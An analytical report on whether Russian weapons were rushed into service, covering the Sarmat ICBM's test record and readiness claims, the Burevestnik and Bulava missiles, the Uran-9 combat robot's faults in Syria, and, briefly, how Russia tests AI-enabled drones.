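The Soviet military accepted the Oko warning system into service years late and told the public nothing. Russia has publicised its newest ICBM, the RS-28 Sarmat, much more. On 1 September 2023 Yuri Borisov, then head of the state space corporation Roscosmos, announced that the Sarmat was on combat duty (Mutalov 2024, *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM*). By then it had one confirmed successful flight, in April 2022, and one failure, in February 2023. In late November 2026 analysts were still studying satellite photographs to work out whether the first Sarmat was in its silo.

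Russian officials still declare missiles ready too early, but that doesn't mean they skip the tests. A premature announcement misleads people, but engineers can keep testing the missile after it. Dropping a test to meet a deadline may leave a fault in the missile that the test would have exposed. There is ample evidence that officials declared the Sarmat ready too early, but much less that anyone dropped a test.

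### Why Russia wants the missile

The Sarmat is the replacement for the R-36M2 Voevoda, a heavy ICBM that carries up to ten nuclear warheads. Yangel's old bureau designed the Voevoda in Soviet Ukraine, and Ukrainian engineers helped to maintain it until Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Each missile had a guaranteed life of 15 years, according to *Russia's Sarmat Missile Saga Reflects an Industry in Crisis* (Starchak, 2023), so the last should have retired by 2007. Russia launched one in 2013 to justify keeping the rest for another five or six years. The armed forces therefore had a sound military reason to want a new missile quickly, regardless of what the president wanted to announce.

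The Makeyev design bureau won the contract for the Sarmat missile in 2011. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, calls this a curious choice because Makeyev was concentrating on submarine-launched missiles and had never designed one so large. CSIS's *RS-28 Sarmat* gives a length of 35.3 metres and a launch weight of 208 tonnes, almost 50% more than the R-16's.

### Promised dates and actual flights

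In March 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented the Sarmat in a televised address about new nuclear weapons. By then Makeyev had carried out only one ejection test, in December 2017. A second followed later in March, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Launches updates* (2026). An ejection test shows that a missile can leave its silo cleanly, but not that it can fly to a target.

The official dates below come mainly from Starchak, Mutalov and The Insider.

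| Date of statement | What officials said | Full flights by then |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | In service in 2018 | None |
| December 2020 | Sergei Karakayev, commander of the missile forces: combat duty in 2022 | None |
| April 2021 | Putin: first fully equipped regiment on combat duty at the end of 2022 | None |
| February 2023 | Putin: deployment is imminent | One success, and a failure the same month |
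| June 2023 | Putin: combat duty "in the near future" | One success, one failure |
| 1 September 2023 | Borisov: already on combat duty | One success, one failure |
| October 2023 | Putin: only administrative procedures remain before mass production | One success, one failure |
| February 2024 | Putin: the armed forces have received the first production missiles | One success, one failure |
| November 2025 | Putin: experimental combat duty in 2025, combat duty in 2026 | One success, two failures, and a third failure later that month |
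| 12 May 2026 | Karakayev: first regiment on combat duty by the end of 2026 | Two successes, three failures |

*London in 200 Seconds*, by Steblivskyi, Liemienov and colleagues at the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, says that Putin has declared the Sarmat ready for deployment at least seven times. That count is about right if it includes promises, but most of Putin's statements were about the coming months. Only Borisov said flatly that the missile was already on duty, and Putin contradicted him about a month later.

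The test programme shrank while officials kept making promises. Russia planned three launches for 2021, cut them to one, and then postponed it to 2022. After that launch succeeded, Dmitry Rogozin, Borisov's predecessor at Roscosmos, promised at least three more that year, but Starchak found that none took place.

### Five known attempts

The Sarmat missile first flew successfully on 20 April 2022, from Plesetsk to the Kura test range in Kamchatka. American officials confirmed that a test in February 2023 failed. The next known attempt, in September 2024, ended in an explosion that destroyed the test silo at Plesetsk and left a large crater. The Russian defence ministry did not acknowledge it. Timothy Wright, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, suggested to Reuters that the first stage had failed to ignite properly or had broken down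 mechanically, and that the missile had then fallen back into the silo or close beside it (CNN, 2024).

The loss of a silo does not by itself show that a missile was rushed. The first test launch of the R-36M2, in March 1986, also ended in an explosion that wrecked the silo, but missiles of that type went on to serve for decades.

On 28 November 2025 people near Dombarovsky, a missile base in southern Russia, filmed a large missile leaving its silo. About seven seconds into the flight its first-stage engine failed, and it tumbled and crashed nearby. Russia did not name the missile, but it was probably a Sarmat. The other candidates were the R-36M2, which Russia apparently had not tested since 2013, and the UR-100NUTTH, which lights its engines inside the silo, unlike the missile in the video.

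The launch on 12 May 2026 succeeded, but sources disagree about where it took place. TWZ's *Russia Plans To Deploy Sarmat ICBM Operationally Later This Year* puts it at Plesetsk. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang 2026) puts it at Dombarovsky, based on independent analysts' comparison of the safety warnings Russia issued before the launch. Dombarovsky is more likely, because the Plesetsk silo was a crater and still showed no sign of repair in November 2025.

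The number of attempts is also uncertain. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Satellite images suggest Russia’s latest nuclear missile test failed* (2024) counted the silo explosion as the fourth failure, but Liang counts it as the second. Geopolitical Monitor lists several more launches, including a success on 1 September 2023. Borisov made his announcement that day, and a year later Mutalov still knew of only one success, in April 2022. The announcement may have led to the report of a launch.

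### Is there a Sarmat in the silo at Uzhur?

The first regiment belongs to the 62nd Missile Division at Uzhur in Siberia. On 18 November 2026 the IISS published Matthew Bint's analysis of satellite photographs taken of the site on 6 June. The photographs show at least six vehicles around an open silo, number 13C, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2026). One was a transporter for loading missile sections, with its empty platform raised almost vertically. Another was carrying a red protective cover about three metres across, the diameter of a Sarmat.

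Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, also reports a crane of a kind that Russian crews have used to install warheads. The IISS concluded that the crew may have loaded a missile. Militarnyi's headline goes further, but no photograph shows a Sarmat, and the same vehicles could have been there to practise with a dummy missile.

If the missile was real, it went into the silo only 25 days after the second successful flight. According to Shoaib, Russia has previously put ICBMs into service after three successful tests. Photographs from 22 October show new activity at Dombarovsky's silo 1A, so a third test may have taken place or been imminent, but the IISS could not tell which.

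The Federation of American Scientists' *Upgrade Underway for Russian Silos to Receive New Sarmat ICBM* identifies six silos in the first regiment, so loading one would still leave most of the regiment to equip. In the photographs the federation examined, crews were rebuilding silo 13C and three others, while the last two had received only minor work. The federation expects Russia to deploy 46 missiles eventually. In *For Putin, Increasing Russia’s Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad’s Modernization* (2026), Starchak thought that deploying even thirty launchers could take about ten years.

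### The documents leaked in July 2026

On 27 July 2026 Dallas Analytics, a Ukrainian intelligence firm, released internal papers from the Russian arms industry, including shipment orders, factory reports and pricing audits. Hancock (2026) writes in *Sarmat Missile Held Back By Repeated Delays Despite Kremlin Boasts* that manufacturers and agencies cut corners.

The clearest example dates from October 2022, when the deadline for Putin's promise of a regiment by the end of the year was close. According to The Insider, Makeyev ordered the Zlatmash plant to ship missile components to the 62nd Division immediately. The manufacturer and the defence ministry had not yet agreed on the technical specifications, so the shipment left without an official accounting document. The missile was listed as "unaccounted for" for almost a year. Workers finished assembling a second missile on 1 December 2022,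 but the plant could not send it because the same paperwork was missing.

Other problems lasted longer. Makeyev did not try to bring its suppliers together to agree on prices until 2025, three years after the first shipment. Russia also had too few of the special railway wagons that carry the missile.

If the missing specifications described how the missile had to perform, the division received it before anyone had settled what its tests were supposed to prove. If they only described the parts for accounting purposes, the shortcut was mostly bureaucratic. Either way, the shipment followed a single successful flight and was meant to meet a political date.

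The Insider does not mention any independent authentication of the papers, and a Ukrainian firm has an obvious interest in embarrassing the Russian arms industry during a war. In October 2023 Putin blamed "administrative and bureaucratic procedures" for the delay, which fits The Insider's account but does not confirm the order of October 2022.

Dallas Analytics also found no evidence in the papers that sanctions had caused the delays. It blamed disorganisation and a supply chain in which each part has only one maker. Starchak gives sanctions more weight. Proton-PM, which makes the Sarmat's propulsion systems, had modern machines sitting idle because Western companies no longer serviced them. The two explanations are compatible, since shipment orders and price audits are unlikely to mention broken machine tools.

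### What two successes in five attempts can prove

The Sarmat has succeeded in two of five known attempts, which gives a simple reliability estimate of 40%. The true figure could be very different because there have been so few attempts. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%.

The interval leaves out reliabilities that would make the test record surprising. If the missile worked only 5% of the time, two or more successes in five flights would occur in about 2.3% of such test series. If it worked 85% of the time, two or fewer would occur in about 2.7%. The exact limits are close to these values, where each chance is 2.5%. Used on many missile programmes, this method would produce intervals that contain the true reliability at least 95% of the time. Based on the flights so far, the Sarmat could therefore be nearly useless or fairly good.

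Counting the attempts differently doesn't narrow the interval much. If Novaya Gazeta Europe is right that there had been four failures by September 2024, the record is two successes in seven, and the interval is about 4% to 71%. Adding a successful third test in October 2026 to Liang's count would give an interval of about 12% to 88%.

Even these wide ranges are calculated as if every flight had the same chance of success, which is doubtful. Engineers try to correct whatever caused a failure, so the missile that flew in May 2026 was probably different from the one that exploded in 2024. The old failures make the current missile look worse than it is if the corrections worked, while the 2022 success makes it look better than it is if they introduced new faults. Counting only the latest version's flights might leave one success in one attempt, which gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%.

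Soviet missiles had longer test records than the Sarmat. According to Starchak, the R-36M made 36 successful test flights before it entered service, and the R-36M2 made 20. Mutalov traces the figure of 20 to the Russian defence ministry. At roughly one attempt a year, the Sarmat would need another 18 years to reach 20 successes, even if it never failed again.

But neither number includes failures, so neither is enough to calculate reliability. With the same method, 20 successes in 20 attempts would put the R-36M2's reliability above 83%, while 20 in 40 would put it between 34% and 66%. The norm of three successes that Shoaib describes has the same weakness, because a missile that works 40% of the time will still get its third success after seven or eight flights on average.

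Such a missile may still be worth deploying. If each Sarmat worked 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of a regiment's six would work is about 95%, and that one could carry ten warheads, so an American planner could not safely ignore the regiment. But this calculation assumes that the missiles fail independently, and a shared engine fault could disable all six. According to Nonproliferation.eu, Russia is likely to aim the Sarmat at hardened targets such as American missile silos. Destroying these requires accuracy, and two successful flights are too few to measure it well.

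Putin made further claims on the day of the May test, including that the missile has a range of more than 35,000 km. The Kura target area is only about 6,000 km from either possible launch site. According to nonproliferation.eu, the current test campaign reportedly includes a flight of more than 15,000 km, which would be a much better check on the missile's range.

### Did anyone drop a test to meet a date?

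In 2023 Starchak described the Sarmat as both rushed and delayed, and wrote that Russia had taken the unique step of putting a missile into service after one successful test. That judgement relied on Borisov's announcement. By October 2025 Putin had admitted that the missile was not yet deployed, and in 2026 Starchak wrote that Russia had been without a technically ready heavy ICBM for more than seven years. If the Sarmat was not really in service, Russia had not yet skipped its remaining test flights.

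There are signs that somebody was able to insist on delaying a launch. RussianSpaceWeb notes that Russia closed airspace for tests in November 2023 and April 2024, but no launches followed. Engineers probably took a few extra weeks to improve reliability before the flight of May 2026. That launch came three days after the Victory Day parade, although a success in time for the parade would have been most useful to Putin. Marshal Nedelin had refused a comparable delay for the R-16.

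The three flights that Rogozin promised for 2022 did not take place, but a shortage of missiles or engines would explain that just as well as a decision to save time. If the leaked order is genuine, the shipment to Uzhur that October is better evidence of haste, because delivery came before steps that should have preceded it.

The first regiment's deployment will give clearer evidence. In January 2026 the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that the Sarmat would complete its final flight tests that year and then be accepted and deployed, according to Army Recognition's *Russia expects final flight tests of RS-28 Sarmat intercontinental missile in 2026* (2026). If the regiment goes on full combat duty before those flights are finished, in order to meet Karakayev's date of the end of 2026, the Sarmat will be a rushed programme in the strict sense. The date is only partly political, since the old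 Voevodas become riskier to operate every year, according to Militarnyi.

Experimental combat duty, a provisional status that the Soviet military also used, makes this harder to judge, because a missile with that status can sit in its silo without anyone claiming that its tests are finished. Putin promised experimental combat duty for 2025, but the Kremlin's English translation called it "combat trials", which sounds like more test launches. The Uran-9 is also hard to judge, because the army accepted it in 2019 but the acceptance date alone does not show which tests came before it.

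### The Burevestnik

Putin also presented the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, in his 2018 address. Its small reactor is supposed to heat the air flowing through the engine, so the missile can fly for many hours without running out of fuel. Putin said then that a test in late 2017 had succeeded. A few months later, American officials told reporters that the longest of four flights had lasted about two minutes.

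Testing a nuclear-powered missile is dangerous even without a rushed schedule, because every crash leaves a reactor at the crash site. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa naval range on the White Sea killed five specialists from Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Some reports give seven deaths. Radiation briefly rose in Severodvinsk, the nearby city where K-19 was built. The defence ministry first said a liquid-fuelled rocket engine was involved, and Rosatom later mentioned an "isotope power source".

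Two months later Thomas DiNanno, an American arms-control official, told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had taken place while a team was recovering a Burevestnik missile that had been on the seabed since a failed test in early 2018. Russia has not confirmed this. If he was right, the deaths resulted from a test failure and a hazardous salvage operation about 18 months later, and no known deadline would explain them.

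Doctors in Arkhangelsk who treated the injured later told journalists that nobody had warned them the patients were contaminated. In 1960, officials had similarly refused to tell doctors which chemical had poisoned the R-16 survivors.

On 26 October 2025 the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours on 21 October. Norway's military intelligence chief confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, though this does not verify the distance. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian weapons manufacturer found to be using German machinery for missile production* (2025), the Novator plant had been making the missile since 2018, seven years before the long flight. The early missiles could have been test missiles, which a factory has to build early in any programme.

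Putin said in early 2024 that testing of the Burevestnik was nearly complete. In November 2025 he gave awards to its designers, and at the end of the year he told the defence ministry's board that work to perfect the missile would continue. Starchak notes that it was still in development. Again, public claims overstated how far testing had progressed, but in this case the military had not put the missile on duty.

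### The Bulava

Russia made early announcements about the Sarmat, but it withheld formal acceptance of the submarine-launched Bulava for years after the developers had cut some of the initial testing. The Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology, which was used to land-based missiles, took on the Bulava project in 1998 after an earlier Makeyev missile had failed three times. By most accounts, the institute saved time and money by skipping some of the usual preliminary launches and moving quickly to flights from a submarine, which began in 2005.

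Roughly half of the launches up to the end of 2009 failed. The chief designer, Yuri Solomonov, resigned as head of the institute in July 2009, and in December another failed launch left a glowing spiral in the sky over Norway. Officials suspected manufacturing defects but could not isolate them because the missiles were not all alike. The defence ministry ordered three identical missiles so that engineers could compare their flights. Two were launched in October 2010, and both launches succeeded.

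After more successful launches, President Dmitry Medvedev announced in December 2011 that the flight tests were complete and that the military would accept the Bulava. The first submarine designed to carry it joined the fleet in January 2013. Another launch failed that September, and the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, ordered five more test launches. Solomonov did not report the missile's formal acceptance until June 2018, more than six years after Medvedev's announcement.

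The missile went onto submarines during the long wait for acceptance, so acceptance was a weaker safeguard than it appears. But the wait did let the military demand more flights after a failure. Starchak expects something similar for the Sarmat: even if Putin announces in 2026 that it has entered service, the official paperwork could take several more years, and test launches will continue until then.

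## How did the Uran-9 combat robot perform in Syria?

The Uran-9, an armed robot about the size of a small tank, performed badly in Syria. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, reported that operators could control it reliably only within 300 to 500 metres among low buildings, compared with an advertised range of about 3 km. The cannon and missile launchers malfunctioned, and the robot could fire only when stationary. These faults suggest that it was poorly tested before it left Russia, but no known deadline explains them, so the Uran-9 is a doubtful example of a rushed programme. The common claim that the army accepted it in 2019 is also doubtful.

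### The vehicle and its operators

The Uran-9 is a tracked vehicle about 5 metres long and 2.5 metres high, with a top road speed of 35 km/h. Army Guide gives its weight as 10 tonnes, while Army Recognition's *Russian Uran-9 combat UGV to complete trials in 2020* (2020) gives 12. Either way, it weighs roughly a quarter as much as a Russian battle tank. Its armour protects it only against small arms and shell splinters.

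The Uran-9 is designed to scout ahead of troops and support them with fire. It is heavily armed for its size, with a 30 mm automatic cannon, a 7.62 mm machine gun, four Ataka guided anti-tank missiles and Shmel-M rockets. The rockets' thermobaric warheads scatter fuel and ignite it, producing a long blast that is especially deadly inside buildings. The manufacturer, 766 UPTK, unveiled the robot at the Army-2016 arms fair, according to Army Technology's *Uran-9*. Way (2019) reported that the defence ministry owned the company but the arms maker Kalashnikov controlled it.

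Nobody rides in the Uran-9. Its operators work in a command post on a KamAZ lorry, where they steer and aim using video from the robot's cameras. One command post serves four robots, according to MilitaryLeak (2021). An operator can also walk near a robot with a portable controller. The robots can follow one another automatically in a column, but they otherwise have little autonomy, and people choose their targets.

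The 3 km range is between the command post and a robot. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, says a team of robots could extend the range to 6 km. That figure probably assumes that the robots relay the signal. Army Guide gives a maximum of 1 km between robots, so if the first is 3 km from the command post, a fourth could be 6 km from it.

### What went wrong

Anisimov worked at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute. He presented his findings at a conference at the naval academy in St Petersburg on 3–6 April 2018, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. The Russian military blog BMPD published them on 16 June. He listed the faults but explained few of their causes, so the explanations below are based on how such equipment normally works.

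The most serious problem was the radio link. Besides the short control range, Anisimov counted 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. Buildings are the most likely reason. A radio signal's power falls at least with the square of the distance, so a link that just works at 3 km has at least 36 times the power it needs at 500 metres and 100 times at 300 metres. In the Syrian streets, walls must have absorbed or scattered all of this surplus, which a few thick ones can do, particularly when the robot's antenna is only a few metres above the ground. Jamming could have had the same effect, but Anisimov's findings don't mention any.

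Operators could briefly lose control of the robot whenever it passed behind a house. If it kept going at its off-road speed of about 24 km/h, it would travel 400 metres uncontrolled in a minute. If it stopped, it would be an easy target. A passing obstacle is a less likely explanation for the two long losses of control. The robot may have stopped where the signal couldn't reach it, or some of its equipment may have broken down. In either case, somebody would probably have had to walk up to it, despite any fighting around it.

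The short range also removed much of the benefit of using a robot. A command post 300 to 500 metres from the enemy is within range of machine guns and shoulder-fired rockets, so the operators were hardly safer than the crew of an armoured vehicle.

The 30 mm cannon had six "delays" and one complete failure. The Russian word for a delay, *zaderzhka*, is also the usual term for a gun stoppage, so the cannon may have jammed six times rather than fired late. The crew of a manned vehicle can often clear a jam in a minute or two, but a robot's operators have to bring it back first, so even a minor fault leaves it without its main weapon until then.

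Anisimov also recorded eight faults in the circuits that send the electrical pulse to launch the anti-tank missiles. Vibration or dust can easily disturb the connections in these circuits. Each robot carries only four missiles, so eight faults could disable two full loads. The thermal sight, which detects heat so the gunner can aim in the dark, failed twice.

Even when the sights worked, the operators could identify targets only within 2 km. The Ataka missile can fly about 6 km, so the operators could not use most of its range without outside help. Their screens were monochrome and low-resolution. An object that is 12 pixels wide on such a screen at 2 km is only four pixels wide at 6 km, too few to distinguish a tank from a lorry.

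The OCH-4 optical station was also supposed to find enemy sights and binoculars. Devices of this kind usually scan an area with a laser and detect light reflected straight back by lenses. The OCH-4 missed the enemy's optics and produced many false signals from the ground and the sky. Windows, windscreens and scraps of metal, all common in towns, also reflect light. The Oko satellites had a similar problem in 1983, when software identified reflections from clouds as missiles, though nobody seems to have come close to acting on the OCH-4's false signals.

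The running gear was also unreliable. The suspension springs and the rollers that support and guide the tracks wore out or broke, and the robot needed frequent repairs in the field. These parts wear out on all tracked vehicles, but a driver on board can hear a damaged roller and feel rough ground. A remote operator has only the camera picture, and so is more likely to drive too hard and miss the first signs of damage.

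The Uran-9's inability to fire on the move was a design flaw rather than a breakdown. Its designers had not stabilised the weapons, sights or sensors. A stabiliser uses gyroscopes to measure the hull's movement and turns the gun the opposite way to keep it on target. Without one, a one-degree pitch of the hull moves the point of aim by about 17 metres at a range of 1 km. Soviet tanks had stabilised guns by the mid-1950s, so the technology was already familiar.

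Anisimov did not say how many rounds the robots fired or how many hours they drove, so we can't calculate a failure rate from his numbers. Six stoppages in 100 rounds would make a cannon useless, but six in 10,000 would be respectable. The 300-metre range and the missing stabilisers are stronger evidence against the Uran-9, since neither depends on how long the trial lasted.

### Anisimov's forecast

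Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots could not yet do their jobs in "classical types of combat operations" and would not be able to for another 10 to 15 years, or until about 2028 to 2033. He blamed their low autonomy, short communication range and difficulty in telling friend from foe. He also thought that a remote operator watching several camera and sensor displays might struggle to understand what was happening and respond in time.

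In the meantime, Anisimov suggested using the robots to storm fixed, well-defended positions, preferably only once and from a standstill, with repair crews close by. Bendett compares this to a kamikaze role. The robots should always accompany other troops, because a breakdown could ruin the whole mission. Anisimov also proposed work on secure radio channels, better optics and navigation that does not depend on satellites.

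The war in Ukraine has already contradicted part of this forecast. Ukrainian forces carried out 22,000 missions with ground robots in three months, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026). Many of these missions moved supplies and wounded soldiers, but some were combat tasks. Anisimov was right that armies would get more use from expendable machines. He was too pessimistic about ground robots in general, though the Uran-9's performance has not contradicted his forecast.

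### What remains unknown

It is unclear how many Uran-9s went to Syria, or when. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) dates their arrival to May 2017 but gives no evidence.

It is also unclear whether the Uran-9s fought anybody in Syria. Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, said in 2018 that Russia had used the robot there. He later became head of Roscosmos and announced the Sarmat's deployment too early. SOFREP was sceptical because nobody had reported seeing a Uran-9 in Syria, while the Uran-6, a mine-clearing robot, had appeared in the news many times. Russia was trying to sell the Uran-9 abroad, so it had good reason to publicise its use in combat.

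Defence Blog's account of Anisimov's report refers to "combat missions", but *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict* (Edmonds and Bendett, 2022) refers to "near-combat conditions", and Bendett's earlier summary of the OCH-4's problems mentions a test range. The robots may have fired at real enemies a few times, or they may have spent the whole trial in a secured area. The results would look worse if the area was secured, because enemy fire and jamming could not have caused any of the faults.

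Some reports of the trial seriously understate the control range. Army Recognition's 2018 article puts it at 33 to 54 metres around high-rise buildings, but Anisimov reported 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings. The mistake may have come from a conversion into yards, since 300 to 500 metres is 328 to 547 yards, and dropping the last digit of each number leaves 32 and 54. A robot with a range of 300 metres could still help soldiers sheltering nearby, while one with a range of 33 metres would be useless anywhere.

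An internal paper on the Uran-9 by the British arms company BAE Systems appears to confirm Anisimov's findings, but it was probably based on them. A Spanish analyst released the paper in 2019. Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* quotes its conclusion that ground robots needed another 10 to 15 years for such complex tasks. Defence Blog's *BAE Systems criticizes Russia's modern unmanned ground vehicle* adds that the sensors could not detect targets beyond 1.25 miles (2 km). Both figures match Anisimov's, and so does much of the wording. Almost everything known about the trial therefore comes from one Russian researcher. He is fairly credible, because a ministry employee had little to gain from inventing faults in a Russian weapon.

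### Was the Uran-9 a rushed programme?

The Uran-9's trial in Syria was not unusual, because the ministry was sending almost everything new there. By February 2017 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had told parliament that the military had tested 162 weapons in the war, according to WYSU's *Russian Defense Minister Says His Military Has Tested 162 Weapons In Syria* (2017). Bendett later put the total at nearly 200. The ministry therefore needed no special reason to include the robot, and nobody has identified a parade, an anniversary or a presidential promise that decided when it went.

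Some signs suggest that industry and officials were impatient. Army Guide lists a Russian order for five Uran-9s, placed in January 2016 and due to close that December, and states that series production began the same year. If so, the ministry was buying robots well before Anisimov reported their faults. But in January 2019 the head of Kalashnikov said the first production batch was nearly complete, so the five may have been trial vehicles. Shoigu also said in 2018 that series production of ground combat robots "may start already this year", but this was a hope rather than a deadline, and he may not have meant the Uran-9.

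It is equally hard to name a test that anyone dropped. Bendett examined a video of earlier trials, presumably filmed in Russia, and noticed that the robot fired its machine gun on the move but its cannon only when stopped. The range was a large field with few obstacles. Anyone who watched those trials closely should have known about the missing stabilisation and realised that a field could reveal little about radio reception in a town. The manufacturer could have driven the robot around an empty village in Russia at almost no cost. It may have done so and ignored the result, but more likely nobody tried.

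The kinds of fault that appeared in Syria support this criticism, because engineers should find broken springs and faulty launch circuits in developmental tests, before a field trial.

A more favourable reading is that the trial did what a trial should. The army had not yet accepted the Uran-9. A ministry institute that had not designed it recorded and counted the faults, then described them at a conference, naming the robot. Bendett writes that such glitches would not be surprising if this was the robot's first trial of the kind. In *The Rise of Russia’s Military Robots*, Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021) describe the Russian approach to military robots as "tolerant of risk and failure". They also warn that Western observers are too quick to dismiss poor results as proof that the effort is for show.

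Tolerating failure makes more sense for a robot than for a fuelled missile. The R-16 killed dozens of people when it failed, while a stranded Uran-9 endangered mainly whoever had to fetch it, and there are no reports of casualties. An army can reasonably learn from mistakes in the field when they do so little harm. But it still has to run the least risky tests first, so that it discovers a problem like a gun with no stabiliser before sending the robot into a combat zone.

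Both readings are partly right because they concern different organisations. The manufacturer's testing seems to have been poor, while the institute's evaluation was thorough and unusually frank. A Soviet researcher could hardly have listed the R-16's faults at a conference within a year or two of the 1960 explosion. Bendett suggests that the frankness reflected the ministry's attitude towards its suppliers, who had been advertising the robot for two years. If the ministry wanted to put pressure on the manufacturer, publicity would have helped.

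### Did the army accept it in 2019?

The makers disputed Anisimov's verdict. In September 2018 an unnamed industry source told Jane's that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment". The Jane's article, *Russia upgrades Uran-9 combat UGV* (2018), also reported that engineers were working on the robot's range, response time and data bandwidth, but did not mention stabilisers. Those three areas overlap heavily with Anisimov's complaints about control, so the makers had apparently accepted some of them. They were also increasing the number of Shmel rockets from six to 12, although a shortage of rockets had not been among the problems.

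The source expected the trials to finish by the end of 2018. In September of that year, the Uran-9 also appeared in Vostok 2018, a large military exercise in eastern Russia.

According to Task & Purpose, Vladimir Dmitriev, the general director of Kalashnikov, told state news outlets in January 2019 that the army had adopted the robot. Military Periscope (2019) reported the same, citing TASS. Most later accounts repeat the date, but it comes from the head of the company that controlled the manufacturer, not from the ministry.

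Two later statements by General Oleg Salyukov, the commander of the Ground Forces, are hard to reconcile with Dmitriev's. In December 2020 he said the state trials of an improved Uran-9 would finish that year. In October 2021 he said the Ground Forces would accept the Uran-9 during 2022 and put it through "experimental military service", according to Cranny-Evans (2021). Large-scale tests would then help decide how many to buy.

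The army may have accepted the original version in 2019 and then started again with the improved one. Dmitriev may also have been describing permission to build a first batch, or exaggerating. Salyukov is the more credible source because he commanded the force that would use the robot and had less reason to advertise it. If he was right, any formal decision came at least three years after Dmitriev's announcement.

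The date of acceptance affects whether the Uran-9 counts as a rushed programme. If the army accepted the robot in January 2019, less than a year after Anisimov's report, it did so before the end of the state trials, which normally come first. Even then, there would need to be evidence that the army was trying to meet a deadline. If it waited until 2022, it spent more than three years on repairs and further trials, which looks more like caution than haste.

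Deliveries began before the date Salyukov gave for acceptance. MilitaryLeak reported in April 2021 that the armed forces had received five complete systems in January, with 20 robots in total, plus two separate robots, and that another batch of five was ready. If those five were also complete systems, the army would soon have 42 robots. Edmonds and Bendett also date the start of acquisition to 2021, and note that the military claimed to have taken the Syrian faults into account. Giving troops a few dozen robots is a reasonable way to test them, as long as nobody treats delivery as proof that they work.

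### From the exercises to Ukraine

In September 2021 Russia used the Uran-9 in Zapad-2021, a joint exercise with Belarus. According to Kommersant's *Российские военные впервые применили роботов «Уран-9» и «Нерехта» на учениях* (2021), the defence ministry called this the robot's first use within regular combat formations. The robots defended a position at the Mulino training ground and covered infantry moving to new positions. The ministry said they destroyed mock enemy troops and armour at distances of 3 to 5 km.

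That would be a large improvement on the 2 km at which operators could identify targets in Syria. But the ministry credited the result to missiles, rockets, cannons and machine guns together, and a 7.62 mm machine gun is not effective much beyond 1.5 km, so the distances probably applied only to the heavier weapons. The operators may also have known where the targets were, because the organisers of an exercise choose the positions. A hit at 5 km therefore shows that the missile flew properly, but not that operators could have found the target through the robot's sights.

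Bendett told Cranny-Evans that by then the ministry was also discussing whether to treat the Uran-9 as expendable in combat. Anisimov had recommended using it this way, but the robot was rather expensive, so the ministry would have to find a role in which it could lose some without serious damage to its budget.

Five months later, in February 2022, with Russia about to invade Ukraine, Edmonds and Bendett predicted that ground robots were unlikely to play a large part, and left the Uran-9 off their list of unmanned systems Russia might use. They were right about the Uran-9. In *From Hype to Humiliation* (October 2025), Kohanets found no verified combat use since the invasion began, and Ukrainska Pravda reported in May 2026 that the robot had disappeared from view. Both sources are Ukrainian and have an interest in mocking Russian weapons, but a deployment would be hard to hide because soldiers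 on both sides constantly film destroyed vehicles. The Oryx website had counted at least 69 lost Russian ground robots by then.

Export customers seem to have been just as cautious. Fediushko's *Russia to export armed ground robots* reported a first foreign request for an export version in 2019. Myanmar's military leaders watched several demonstrations over the years, but no public contract followed, according to Kohanets.

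Nobody has officially explained why the Uran-9 was not used in the war. The army had few of them, and small drones now attack vehicles dozens of kilometres behind the front, which makes a large, lightly armoured and costly robot a poor investment. The radio problem also remained. Russia turned instead to small, cheap robots, mostly for carrying supplies. Many of these depended on Starlink satellite terminals until Russian units lost access to them in February 2026. The robots then went back to using radio links, which hills and Ukrainian jamming often interrupt. Some operators now ride on the robots to keep control of them.

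Even if the ministry learned from Anisimov's report, not every manufacturer did. In October 2026 Russia demonstrated the Shturm, Uralvagonzavod's remotely controlled version of the T-72 tank. Militarnyi's *Russia Deploys Shturm Heavy Robotic System During Military Exercises* (2026) relays a report that the vehicle repeatedly lost its radio link during the exercise, and that the organisers put a driver inside before showing it to Putin.

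## How do Russia and China test AI-enabled weapons now?

Russia sends many AI-enabled drones to the front early and pays for mass production of the ones that work. China has a more orderly sequence of trials in theory, but its army has not fought a major war since 1979. Neither country is known to have published trial results for an AI-enabled weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how often these weapons pick the wrong target.

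Unlike the Uran-9, a drone with target-recognition software can finish an attack after losing contact with its operator, which makes the software very attractive where jamming is heavy.

### Who tests drones in Russia

Russia's defence ministry has had a research and testing centre for robotics since 2014 and a department for AI since 2022. Little public evidence connects either with the drones now in use. Most recent evidence concerns newer organisations.

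The best-documented example is Rubicon, a Russian centre for unmanned systems that the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, created in August 2024. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), the centre has separate test detachments for heavy attack drones, unmanned boats, ground robots and air defences. Its research staff include groups for computer vision, AI, and field testing and validation. Its combat detachments receive equipment directly from the manufacturers and report back to them directly, so engineers can learn quickly about faults found at the front.

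Rubicon also has to destroy targets, and most of its people do that. In spring 2026, only about 270 of its roughly 5,000 personnel worked in its seven departments, including research and development. It had more than tripled in size in a year and lowered its recruitment standards to do so. There have also been several attempts to overhaul it, including by shrinking or removing its research centre. Under this much pressure, the unit has little reason to hold back a promising drone for a longer trial.

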